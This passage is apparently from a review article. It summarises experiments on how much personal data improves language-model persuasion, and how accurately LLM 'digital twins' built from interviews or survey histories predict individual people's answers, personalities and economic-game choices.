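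The figure is easy to misquote. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used it to plan their own experiment and described it as an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion with personalisation. Studies comparing models with people don't settle what personalisation adds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven such studies with 17,422 participants and found essentially no overall difference (a standardised effect of 0.02), but only one of its 12 estimates involved personalisation, and it came from Salvi and colleagues.

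### Three ways to personalise a conversation

A far larger study isolated the effect of personalisation by comparing language models with and without information about the participant. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that tried to change their minds, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways.

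- They added the participant's initial rating, and a written explanation of it in the participant's own words, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models further on data that included participants' ratings and explanations, together with nine demographic and political facts such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a separate "reward model" to predict from all this information how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

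Across all three methods, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method in any of the experiments added more than 1 point. By contrast, instructing models to use facts and evidence raised the effect of a conversation from 8.34 to 10.60 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different post-training differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points.

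The small gain doesn't mean the models were bad at predicting what participants believed, because the researchers had given them each participant's rating and reasons. The models instead had to work out which argument would persuade each participant, and someone can know a friend's opinions very well without knowing what would change them. In Riemer and colleagues' terms, the test was closer to functional than to literal theory of mind.

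Even the models without personal data could learn something about the participant, since people reveal their views in conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. This may be partly because the models could respond to what the person said and partly because they had time to make more arguments. The 0.43 points therefore measure what personal data added to a conversation in which the model could already learn about the person.

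### Donation appeals with a false profile

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, measured what people did with very small amounts of money. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read six short social media posts appealing for donations to cancer charities. They could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts, and people wrote the rest.

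Two of the six posts were generic, two were written for the participant's own demographic group, and two were written for a contrasting group. The 24 groups were defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. An older, religious, right-leaning man, for example, would see falsely personalised posts written for young, non-religious, left-leaning women. This control creates a greater mismatch than swapping two people at random, because random pairs usually have something in common.

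In the first experiment, personalised posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, but they raised more than falsely personalised ones. In the second, they received 13.7% of the ten-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalised ones. The gain over generic posts was about a quarter of a cent. Because the posts competed for the same bonus, the result shows which charities people preferred to give to. It does not show that personalising every appeal would increase total donations.

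Human writers in the second experiment wrote the personalised posts for their own demographic group and were advised to think about what would convince them to donate. They could therefore rely on projection, as spouses often do when predicting each other's wishes. However, the effect of personalisation on donations did not differ reliably between posts by people and by GPT-4.5.

Participants also rated how persuasive each post was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's generic and personalised posts scored almost the same, 4.94 and 4.93, while its falsely personalised posts scored 4.55. Using the correct profile therefore did not improve these ratings, although the model had adapted its writing enough for a wrong profile to lower them. Ratings of human-written posts did not differ significantly between the three versions.

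### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Tailored messages usually look effective when compared with messages written for the opposite kind of person, and less effective when compared with a good generic message. Some experiments don't include a generic version. Dalmiere and colleagues gave 835 Americans texts on ten political issues, and every text written by a language model was personalised. GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. This shows that personalisation doesn't guarantee persuasion, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4's texts would have been more or less persuasive without it.

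In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) compared ads written by language models with ads written by human experts. When both were tailored to openness or neuroticism, people with the matching trait liked them about equally, preferring the model's ad 51.1% of the time. In a separate experiment, the ads used appeals that required no information about the reader, such as references to authority or to what most people do, and participants preferred the model's ad 59.1% of the time.

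The outcome measured also matters. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the recipient's psychological profile. Its seven small studies, with 1,788 participants in total, relied mostly on people's ratings of the messages, and someone may find a message appealing without changing their mind. In political advertising, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that ads tailored to personality remained more persuasive than untargeted ones even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. Targeting by personality may therefore make messages more persuasive in some settings. The experiments that found little benefit mostly used demographic facts or stated opinions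 instead.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for their result, which correspond to the two possibilities in the example of messages A and B. First, the most persuasive argument for a policy may depend on the policy and not on the audience, so that everyone should receive the same message. Second, GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups think. Third, it may have judged the typical member of a group correctly but treated everyone in the group as typical, so that a Democrat with unusual views received a message for a stereotypical Democrat. More capable models may make fewer mistakes about groups and individuals, but this would add little if most people respond to the same arguments in the same way.

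Hackenburg and Margetts cite research in which political messages changed the opinions of different demographic groups by broadly similar amounts. They also cite an experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which targeting by demographic and political attributes helped, but only on some issues. To find out how much targeting could achieve, researchers can randomly assign a large number of people to read one of several messages and check whether any known characteristic predicts which message works best. They can estimate only how groups of similar people respond, because nobody can read two messages for the first time from the same starting opinion.

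People differ far more in how they respond to products than in how they respond to political arguments. Someone without a dog has no use for dog food, however well the ad is written, so advertisers benefit from knowing who owns a dog. This helps explain the clear drop in clicks that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found when Facebook users saw ads chosen for other people.

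## Simulations of 1,052 interviewed Americans

Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and compared its predictions with each person's survey answers, personality scores and choices in games played for real money. The transcripts gave the model much richer evidence about each person than the few facts or traits that personalised messages usually draw on. The comparison also measured prediction directly, which a message's effect on opinion does not.

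The first version of the study, from November 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its headline figure was 85%, the ratio of the simulations' accuracy to participants' retest consistency. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the study, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, lists this figure among its key takeaways. The current version, from November 2026, has a new title and uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its main text gives raw accuracy and retest consistency side by side instead of their ratio.

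### The interviews

The interview script was a slightly shortened version of the one used by the American Voices Project, which interviews a representative sample of Americans about their lives. Outsiders had written it, so the team could not tailor its questions to the tests that followed. The script begins by asking for "the story of your life" and allows about ten minutes for the answer. Later questions cover family, work, the neighbourhood, health, politics, race, religion, money and hopes for the future.

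Participants talked to an AI interviewer, and knew that it was one. It repeated three steps.

1. It read one of 99 scripted questions aloud and transcribed the spoken answer.
2. GPT-4o added short notes about the person, for example that they were born in New Hampshire and probably liked the outdoors.
3. Using these notes and the latest part of the conversation, GPT-4o either wrote a follow-up question or moved on, within a time limit for each topic.

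If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child, the AI interviewer might ask about favourite trails. If someone answered a question about their profession with "I am a dentist", it would go to the next question. In an average interview, it asked 82 follow-up questions and the participant spoke about 6,500 words. In a small pilot, simulations built from its transcripts predicted survey answers as accurately as simulations built from human interviewers' transcripts.

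After the interview, participants completed the General Social Survey's core questions, a 44-item personality questionnaire, five economic games and five social science experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Of the 1,458 people whom the recruitment firm counted as finishing the first round, 1,052 finished the second.

### Five personas for each participant

Opus 5.5 answered the same questions as each participant five times, with a different persona each time.

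- **Demographics.** Political ideology, party, race, gender and age.
- **Self-description.** A short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves, as they might for a stranger.
- **Survey.** The participant's answers to the General Social Survey and the personality questionnaire, without those to the questions being predicted.
- **Interview.** The full transcript.
- **Combined.** The transcript and the survey answers.

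The model received one persona and up to four questions at a time, and had to choose from the same options as the participant. It had no training on other participants' answers. In a trial with 64 participants, raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum kept accuracy with the interview at about 72% but cost almost four times as much.

### Survey answers

The table shows exact agreement on the 150 survey questions that remained after removing 27 that the interviewer had also asked. The last column shows what share of the gap between the most common answer and the retest each predictor closed.

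| Predictor | Exact agreement | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Combined | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with combined persona | 75.2% | 79% |
| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 100% |

The combined persona scored 72.8, closing about two thirds of the gap between 59.3 and 79.5. Demographics closed only about a twentieth of it, and people's short descriptions of themselves did no better.

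GPT-4o with the interview gets 65.6% of the 150 questions right. Dividing that by the retest score gives 0.83, close to the original headline figure, but the same predictions close only 31% of the gap. Opus 5.5 is about four points more accurate than GPT-4o, both with the interview and with demographics alone. The interview's lead over demographics was 9.4 points with GPT-4o and 9.0 with Opus 5.5. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from better knowledge of how Americans answer such questions, rather than from better use of what a person said in the interview.

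The two-thirds figure is probably slightly too high. The survey answers in the persona came from the same round as the answers it had to predict, so both may reflect a passing mood or a habit of that day, whereas participants' own retest spanned two weeks. When Park and colleagues scored the combined simulations against the second round instead, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, while accuracy with demographics barely changed. If the most common answer is about as accurate in the second round as in the first, the combined persona closes about 56% of the gap. The interview also moves ahead of the survey answers by 0.85 points.

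The team also trained decision trees, a conventional machine-learning method, on participants' other survey answers and demographics. These reached 72.6%, about the same as the combined simulations and better than Opus 5.5 with the survey persona. But they were trained on about 840 other people's answers to each question they predicted. With only 200 such answers, they reached 69.8%, about the same as a simulation given the person's interview but nobody's answers to the question. So a language model is most useful for questions that few or no people have answered yet.

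It was also much better than decision trees at using the interviews. The team converted each transcript into a list of numbers summarising its content and trained the trees on those. The trees reached 61.6% accuracy, slightly below the 62.1% they reached from five demographic facts.

The most accurate predictor, at 75.2%, used both approaches. It was Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight language model that the researchers fine-tuned on participants' interviews and answers, including answers to the target questions. Its score shows that the personas contain more usable information than Opus 5.5 extracted from them. Like the trees, though, it did better partly because it had seen how other people answered the same questions.

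### The person or the default

Park and colleagues checked whether the simulations of 200 participants were closer to the real person's answers or to the model's default answers, which it gives without a persona. Simulations based on demographics matched the default answers 75% of the time and the person's answers 61% of the time. Those based on the combined persona matched the default answers 64% of the time and the person's answers 73% of the time.

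Random changes from the default would have lowered agreement with the person too, but the combined simulations moved towards the person's real answers. Peng and colleagues found the opposite with digital twins built from survey answers. The choice of questions may be part of the reason, since Ahn and colleagues found that models recover far more about individuals on some sets of questions than on others.

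In a harder comparison, the researchers replaced the default with a demographic stereotype. They asked whether each simulation agreed more often with the person or with a simulation given only the person's demographics. The combined simulations agreed more often with the person, but only by 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 6.1). Simulations based on a one-paragraph self-description agreed more often with the demographic simulation, by 15.6 points. The self-description evidently did little to stop the model from treating the person as a typical member of a group.

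### Personality and economic games

Richer personas improved predictions of personality but not of choices in the economic games. The table gives mean absolute errors, on a scale from 1 to 5 for the Big Five traits and from 0 to 1 for the games.

| Predictor | Error, Big Five | Error, economic games |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Average for everyone | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 0.65 | 0.27 |
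| Self-description | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Survey | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Combined | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Participants' own retest | 0.30 | 0.21 |

For personality, the interview alone closed about a quarter of the gap between the average and the retest, and the combined persona closed about half. The study's main personality result is a correlation, which was 0.73 with demographics, 0.83 with the interview, 0.86 with the combined persona and 0.95 for the retest. Like correlations across questions, these are higher when predictions match the pattern that most people share, so demographics could reach 0.73 while being no more accurate than predicting the average for everyone.

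The correlation across people is more informative. Averaged over the traits, it was 0.56 for predictions from the interview, compared with 0.86 for the retest. Predictions from Facebook Likes had a correlation of about 0.43, without a correction for measurement error. Two hours of conversation therefore appear to reveal more about personality than a list of Likes, though the samples and questionnaires differed. Predictions from the interview were also clearly better than guessing the average for everyone, which was not true of the older models' predictions from Facebook posts.

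In the five games, by contrast, none of the five personas was clearly more accurate than predicting that everyone makes the average choice, and adding the interview or survey answers did not reduce the error. In the dictator game, participants divided $5 between themselves and another participant, who had no say. In the public goods game, four players each chose how much of $4 to put into a common pot, which was doubled and shared equally among them. Two other games measured trust and repayment, and the fifth was a prisoner's dilemma.

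Within each game, the richer personas helped the model slightly in judging who would be more generous. The average correlation across people was 0.11 using the interview, compared with 0.04 using demographics, but this still accounts for only about 1% of the variation in people's choices. Participants' own earlier choices had a correlation of 0.44 with their later ones, so there was some room for better predictions. In a subset of 200 participants, only 53% of choices were the same after two weeks.

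The fine-tuned model's error was only 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. It could beat the average by predicting something closer to the median choice in each game, without telling players apart.

Park and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to "hyper-rationality", the simulations' tendency to choose whatever earns the most money. In the public goods game, a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, so someone who cared only about their own earnings would contribute nothing. Many people contribute anyway. Giving the simulations richer personas did not change this tendency, and after fine-tuning the model contributed too much.

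A shortage of evidence in the interviews may matter as much. Opus 5.5 searched 200 transcripts for clues about how participants would play the games. No participant had said how they would play, and it found a basis for inferring a choice in only 5.5% of cases. The values people describe in an interview may not show what they do when generosity costs them money and nobody they know is watching. The researchers suggest adding records of behaviour or questions about hypothetical divisions of money. For now, the evidence that the simulations predict what people say about themselves and society is much stronger than the evidence that they predict what people choose when money is at stake.

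### Retrieval and inference

Park and colleagues identify two ways a transcript helps. In retrieval, the model finds an answer the person gave while talking about something else. A participant asked about health might say they are too ill to work, which also answers a survey question about employment. In inference, the model combines what the person said with general knowledge to work out an answer they never gave. For example, the participant's years on disability implied they had no supervisor.

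The interview states the answer to about one in ten scored questions and gives a basis for answering about four in ten. It states or implies the answer to 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes and 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. Survey answers were therefore the better source for attitudes, while interviews were better for subjects such as work, religion and well-being.

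Inferences also differ in how much they depend on the individual. One participant said they did not really trust banks "with the way banks have been going lately", which bears directly on a question about confidence in banks. Another called themselves "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations", from which the model could infer a view on the death penalty. The second inference relies on what liberals usually think, so it will be wrong for a liberal who supports the death penalty, unless that person mentioned it.

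To test whether the two mechanisms matter, the team removed survey questions from the score, starting with those whose answers were most likely to appear in a transcript. Simulations with a transcript became less accurate relative to retest consistency, while those without one did not. The same happened when the team removed the questions easiest to answer by inference.

Neither mechanism explains the whole benefit. When the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied an answer, the simulations based on interviews were still five percentage points more accurate than those based on demographics. Many clues may together have helped predict the answer, though each was too weak for a labeller to mark the answer as implied. A search tool would miss such clues, but the study doesn't establish that they caused the difference.

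### Shorter interviews and summaries

When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the model's accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Choosing the most common answer scores 59.3%, so the model kept about 77% of its improvement over that baseline. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, because random deletion leaves fragments from the whole conversation, whereas a short interview would have to skip topics or cover each one more superficially.

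The team also had a language model reduce each transcript to bullet points, which removed the participant's way of speaking but kept the facts. Accuracy with the bullet points was 68.7%, which preserved about 93% of the improvement. The simulations therefore relied mainly on the facts in the interviews and very little on the participants' way of speaking.

Two other studies also found diminishing returns, though one was less favourable to summaries. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built digital twins of 500 members of a long-running German survey panel. Predictions improved as the model received more of a person's past answers, but the last quarter of the information added little. Past answers presented as a dialogue worked better than a written summary of them. In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) simulated public figures from years of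 published interviews. Raising the number of past answers in the prompt from 100 to 1,000 improved accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions only from 87.3% to 89.3%. For people this famous, however, a model given only the name already scored 85.9%.

### Remaining distortions

Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions in the simulated population as a whole. The combined persona removed a median of 53.5% of the discrepancy left by demographics, but eliminated none of the distortions.

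Simulated answers varied less than real ones, with 70% of the real spread when the model was given demographics and 87% when it was given the combined persona. Even good predictions of individuals vary less than real answers. The simulations also tied people's opinions too closely to their politics, which affects individual predictions more directly. Participants' attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with their political ideology, compared with 0.57 in simulations based on demographics and 0.38 in those based on the combined persona. The exaggerated link will produce errors about anyone with an unusual mixture of views.

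The simulations also exaggerated the effects of the five experiments that participants took part in. The typical simulated effect was 8.2 times the real one when the simulations used demographics and 4.9 times when they used the combined persona. Excluding one study with almost no real effect, a researcher who chose sample sizes based on the interview simulations would recruit 3 to 20 people per group, but detecting the real effects requires 21 to 145.

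### How far the results extend

Richer personas made accuracy more even across political groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 percentage points with demographics and 5.2 points with the combined persona. These groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers. But the gap between religious attendance groups grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

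All participants were Americans from an online research panel who were interviewed in English. Only 2.3% had not finished high school, against a recruitment target of 10.6%. The main simulations used a single commercial model, which its developer may change. The second round came only two weeks after the first, so the study did not test how long an interview remains useful for predicting someone whose circumstances or opinions change.

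Three of the researchers founded Simile, which sells companies simulated consumers. According to Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, the company reached a $2 billion valuation in July 2026 and claims 85 to 99% accuracy based on its own figures.

Interviews are expensive to collect. Participants received $60 for the first round, so the method makes most sense when researchers will reuse each interview for many questions. The interview also has to cover relevant subjects. For example, Park and colleagues say an interview about fashion would not be worth collecting to predict how someone exercises.

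## The Columbia test of digital twins in 19 new studies

When researchers at Columbia University set out to test digital twins in 2025, the interviews that Park and colleagues had collected were not public. The Columbia team ran long surveys instead and released the answers for anyone to use. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe the dataset in *Database Report*. It is called Twin-2K-500, after its roughly 2,000 people and 500 questions.

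### The dataset and its first result

The surveys came in four waves. Of the 2,509 Americans who completed the first wave, 2,058 completed all four. They spent an average of 2.4 hours and earned $37. The first three waves contained six kinds of question.

- 14 about demographics
- 279 from 19 personality tests
- 85 testing cognitive abilities, such as numeracy and financial literacy
- 34 about economic preferences, such as attitudes to risk
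- 48 from 16 well-known experiments on biases in judgement
- 40 asking whether the participant would buy a product at a given price

The fourth wave repeated the last two kinds, two to four weeks after participants had first answered them. This gave a measure of retest consistency.

Toubia and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, each person's answers to the first four kinds of question and had it predict their answers to the other 88. Its accuracy was 71.7%, counting exact matches on yes-or-no questions and giving credit for near misses on the rest. When people answered the same questions again, their new answers predicted their earlier ones with 81.7% accuracy, so the twins reached 88% of retest consistency. But random answers scored 59.2%, or 72% of retest consistency, and a later reanalysis by Ahn and colleagues found that giving everyone the average answer was more accurate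 than the twins. Other formats, prompts and models produced accuracies between 67.9% and 71.9%.

The human participants reproduced almost all the published effects in the 16 experiments, and the twins reproduced about half. In one experiment, a flu kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine prevents the flu but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins.

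### New questions for the same people

Many of those experiments are famous, so a language model may have been trained on descriptions of them. Peng and colleagues therefore invited the same participants to 19 further studies, many using unpublished material. The subjects included privacy, hiring, luxury goods, political donations and the sharing of misinformation. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people took part, many of them in several studies, and their twins then answered the same questions. The researchers had preregistered 164 outcomes, publicly committing to them in advance. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* reports that the study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

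The main twins used GPT-4.1 with a "full persona", a transcript of about 128,000 characters containing all of a person's earlier answers. The table compares them with the same model given only the 14 demographic facts or nothing about the person, and with random answers. Accuracy is range-scaled, and the correlation is calculated across people.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
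|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full persona was 0.014 more accurate than no persona. Its lead of 0.002 over demographics alone could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The full persona improved the correlation, which was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Some of that 4% comes from differences between versions of a question.

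The twins' average answer to a question also differed from the human average, typically by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about the error one would expect from asking only ten people.

### Why the order improved and accuracy hardly did

Peng and colleagues give an example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A model given their full personas might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are one point off, so the accuracy is 0.83 with or without the personas, but only the predictions from full personas put the two people in the right order.

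Weak correlations also allow little improvement in accuracy, even when predictions are at the right level. As with personality predicted from Likes, evidence that correlates at r with people's answers can at best reduce the typical error to roughly √(1 − r²) times the error from giving everyone the average. That factor is 0.989 for a correlation of 0.145 and 0.980 for one of 0.197. The average error in this study was about a quarter of the scale, so raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 should improve accuracy by only about 0.002. The difference in the table is the same, but this is partly luck, because the twins' predictions were often at the wrong level.

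The improvement is easier to see when the correlation rises more. On the real question about lacking control, the correlation rose by 0.45 and full personas reduced the average error by 14%, although accuracy rose by only 0.015.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for systematic differences between twins and people. They had not preregistered this part of the analysis and describe it as exploratory. They identified five distortions. For the first two, insufficient individuation and stereotyping, they measured how far the full-persona twins' answers were from three other sets of answers.

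| Full-persona twins compared with | Average distance (share of scale) | Equivalent on a scale from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Twins given only demographics | 0.132 | 0.8 points |
| The model without a persona | 0.175 | 1.1 points |
| The real people | 0.252 | 1.5 points |

*Insufficient individuation* means that twins stay too close to the model's default answers. Their answers were closer to those defaults than to the answers of the people they represented, and varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In the original survey, for example, about one person in five did not approve of a physician's decision to operate on a patient, but every twin did.

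The test is less conclusive than it looks. Human answers contain chance variation that no model can predict, so even a good prediction may be closer to another prediction than to the person's answer. Good predictions also vary less than real answers. If the evidence correlates with people's answers at 0.197, the best predictions would have only about a fifth of the human spread. Peng and colleagues propose matching the human spread as a benchmark for better twins, but adding random variation to the predictions would be enough to meet it.

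*Stereotyping* means relying too much on demographics. The evidence for it is that the full-persona twins, which had hundreds of other answers to draw on, were still closest to the twins that had only demographic facts. In the example of the two people who chose 2 and 4, a stereotyping model gives both a 3 because people of their age, income and politics tend to choose it. Some closeness is inevitable because the full persona includes the same 14 facts. The twins would also be close if the other answers had little bearing on the new questions, and then the model would be right to rely on demographics.

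*Representation bias* means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. The researchers calculated each twin's accuracy over all the questions the person had answered, and trained a machine-learning model to predict it from the person's demographics. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate attendance at religious services. They were also more accurate for political moderates than for people who were very liberal or very conservative. One possible cause is that language models were trained on less text by or about some groups. Another is that moderates give more typical answers, which would help any predictor that stays near the middle of the scale.

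*Ideological bias* appears in average answers. Peng and colleagues preregistered 31 broader comparisons between twins and people, and in several of them the twins differed from people in a consistent direction. For example, twins were more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. They gave more trusting answers about other people and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. The researchers call these tendencies "pro-technology" and "pro-human". The two can conflict. When twins rated the creativity of ideas, they gave lower ratings to ideas attributed to humans. In the original survey, about 45% of people supported more deportations of immigrants living in the country illegally, compared with 26% of twins.

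*Hyper-rationality* means answering with more knowledge or better reasoning than the person has. The researchers tested it with questions that have correct answers and with experiments in which people usually depart from textbook rationality. The clearest example comes from the original survey, in which about 10% of people and 98.8% of twins correctly answered that 54 African countries belong to the United Nations. In the new studies, twins also did not show the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when one that is clearly worse than it is added. Giving the model a person's wrong answers on cognitive tests was evidently not enough to make it predict that person's other mistakes.

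Peng and colleagues asked 68 human experts, mainly academics and managers, to predict the average results of five of the experiments for humans and for digital twins. The experts predicted the twins' results less accurately than the humans' results.

### Topics on which twins did better

Correlations across people were higher on questions about cognitive skills and how people interact with technology. Among social questions, twins did relatively well on conflict, helping others and personality. They did worse on politics and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable than another. On the latter, the twins seemed to give the more acceptable answer more often than people did.

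*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested twins of Dutch survey respondents. The distribution of the twins' answers was closest to that of the real answers on family, politics and religion, and furthest from it on leisure and personality. The Columbia result on politics was different, but the two are compatible, because a model can match how many people hold each political opinion without correctly predicting who holds it. Accuracy in the Dutch study was also similar across age groups, sexes and household types. It varied much more with the question and with how typical a person's answers were. Twins did worst on questions that drew varied answers and for people who tended to give rare ones.

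### Would better models, data or prompts change the result?

Defenders of digital twins can argue that the Columbia team tested one way of building them at one moment. Toubia and colleagues had described their own first results as a lower bound. *Database Report* and the later studies can only measure the systems that researchers built. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which tests twins on the same data with newer models, gives the same caution about its own estimates.

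Peng and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on Twin-2K-500. They also tried Centaur, which other researchers had trained on more than 60,000 people's choices in psychology experiments, but it did worse than GPT. The highest correlation from any of these variations was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. Replacing the transcript with a summary a tenth as long made little difference.

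Four other attempts from 2026 changed the data or how the model received it. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from a long-running German household survey not designed for the purpose. Jia and colleagues used retrieval, in which a program searches a person's earlier answers for those most relevant to the new question and adds them to the persona. The other two used Twin-2K-500. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) used a program to identify which answers matter for a particular task, and *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) reorganised each person's answers under three headings.

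The table shows how much each method improved accuracy over its baselines. The questions and scoring differ between studies, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

| Twins | Baseline | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia, full persona | No personal information | 1.4 |
| Columbia, full persona | Demographics | 0.2 |
| German panel, all earlier answers | No personal information | 10.8 |
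| German panel, all earlier answers | Demographics | 5.6 |
| Dutch panel, with retrieval | No personal information | 5.3 |
| Dutch panel, with retrieval | Background facts | 2.4 |
| Discovered persona, purchases only | Full transcript | 5.0 and 6.8 (two waves) |
| Structured history | Full transcript | 1.3 and 1.2 (two models) |

The German panel provides the strongest evidence that better data help. Kinzinger and Hartmann gave three open-weight models up to 766 of a person's answers and tested them on 183 other answers. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the Columbia figure. Extra answers helped most on questions where the model's default was often wrong. The distortions also looked different, with one model's answers varying almost exactly as much as people's did and another's varying slightly more.

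But this test was easier in one important way than Columbia's, in which participants answered new questions on new subjects. The researchers drew the 183 questions at random from the same survey as the answers in the persona, so the persona usually contained answers on closely related subjects. They removed near-duplicates, but someone's occupation and working hours are still strong clues to their income. The German panel also includes many refugees and other migrants, and 22% of the test questions concerned migration and integration, on which these groups probably differ from other residents in predictable ways. The high correlation therefore shows that a long survey history can help a good deal in predicting answers to related questions, but it is weaker evidence about questions on unfamiliar subjects.

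The Dutch test was stricter, because the personas contained only answers from before 2023 and the twins had to predict answers given in 2023 to a different set of surveys. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of a person's answers exactly. Adding 34 background facts raised this to 50.7%, adding a written summary of earlier answers to 52.1%, and adding retrieved answers to 53.1%. The best result from any model was 53.6%. When Jia and colleagues sorted people into groups with similar answers, the groups based on the twins' answers barely matched those based on people's real answers.

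Jia and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters less than the design of the persona. But the best of their three models beat the worst by 2.6 points on exact agreement when both used retrieval, slightly more than the gain from adding both retrieval and the summary to background facts.

**Discovered personas.** Deng and colleagues worked only on the 40 questions about buying products. Their program proposed traits that might affect purchases, found the relevant survey answers and kept a trait if it improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products. It kept two, restraint in spending and a preference for distinctive brands. The final persona used seven of a person's answers, plus instructions about when to apply each trait. In one case, a participant who avoided mainstream brands turned down a mainstream brand of chicken wings at $12.98. The model predicted this from the short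 persona but not from the full transcript.

On 30 new people and 20 new products, the new persona raised accuracy over the transcript from 57.3% to 62.3% against people's first answers and from 55.8% to 62.6% against their later ones. GPT-5.4, a larger model, reached only about 61% with the full transcript. People's first and later answers agreed 85% of the time, so the new persona closed about a fifth of the gap between the transcript's accuracy and that 85%. The same approach produced no detectable gain on the experiments about biases in judgement.

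Some of the gain may have come from the instructions' general guidance about prices and brands rather than from knowing the person better. Deng and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to the same seven answers and to features of the products. Giving the tree another person's answers changed none of its yes-or-no predictions on the test cases, so it was predicting purchases from the products alone. The twins may have partly done the same.

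**Structured histories.** Ye and colleagues divided each history into the person's background, way of making decisions, and values and priorities. In a test with 100 people, one small model was 1.27 points more accurate with these structured histories than with the full transcript, and another was 1.19 points more accurate. The section on values and priorities, which includes budgets and attitudes to risk, accounted for most of the gain. Letting the model draw bolder inferences when it wrote the profile did not reliably help. Most of the improvement was again on purchases, which made up a third of the scored answers. When the researchers weighted the 17 tasks equally, the gain remained statistically significant for only one model.

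The defence is therefore partly right. A better-organised persona can improve predictions on a particular task, and more relevant data can improve them substantially. The case for waiting for better models is weaker so far. The models in these studies already have more capable successors, but when Park and colleagues moved from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5, the advantage of using interviews over demographics hardly changed.

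The 500 answers themselves may also limit how well any model can predict. To check this, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, on other participants' answers to each new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on the full personas and answers of 650 people. The twins were given no one's answers to the new questions, but they matched XGBoost trained on about 180 people in correlation and about 75 in accuracy.

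XGBoost's score isn't a strict upper limit, since a language model can use the meaning of questions that decision trees treat as columns of numbers. Still, the low score suggests that much of what determined people's answers to the new questions was not in their old answers. An equally strict test of the German panel would be to withhold every answer on a subject such as housing and then predict those answers. This would show how much of the panel's advantage depends on related questions in the persona.

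## How much of a person's stable differences language models recover

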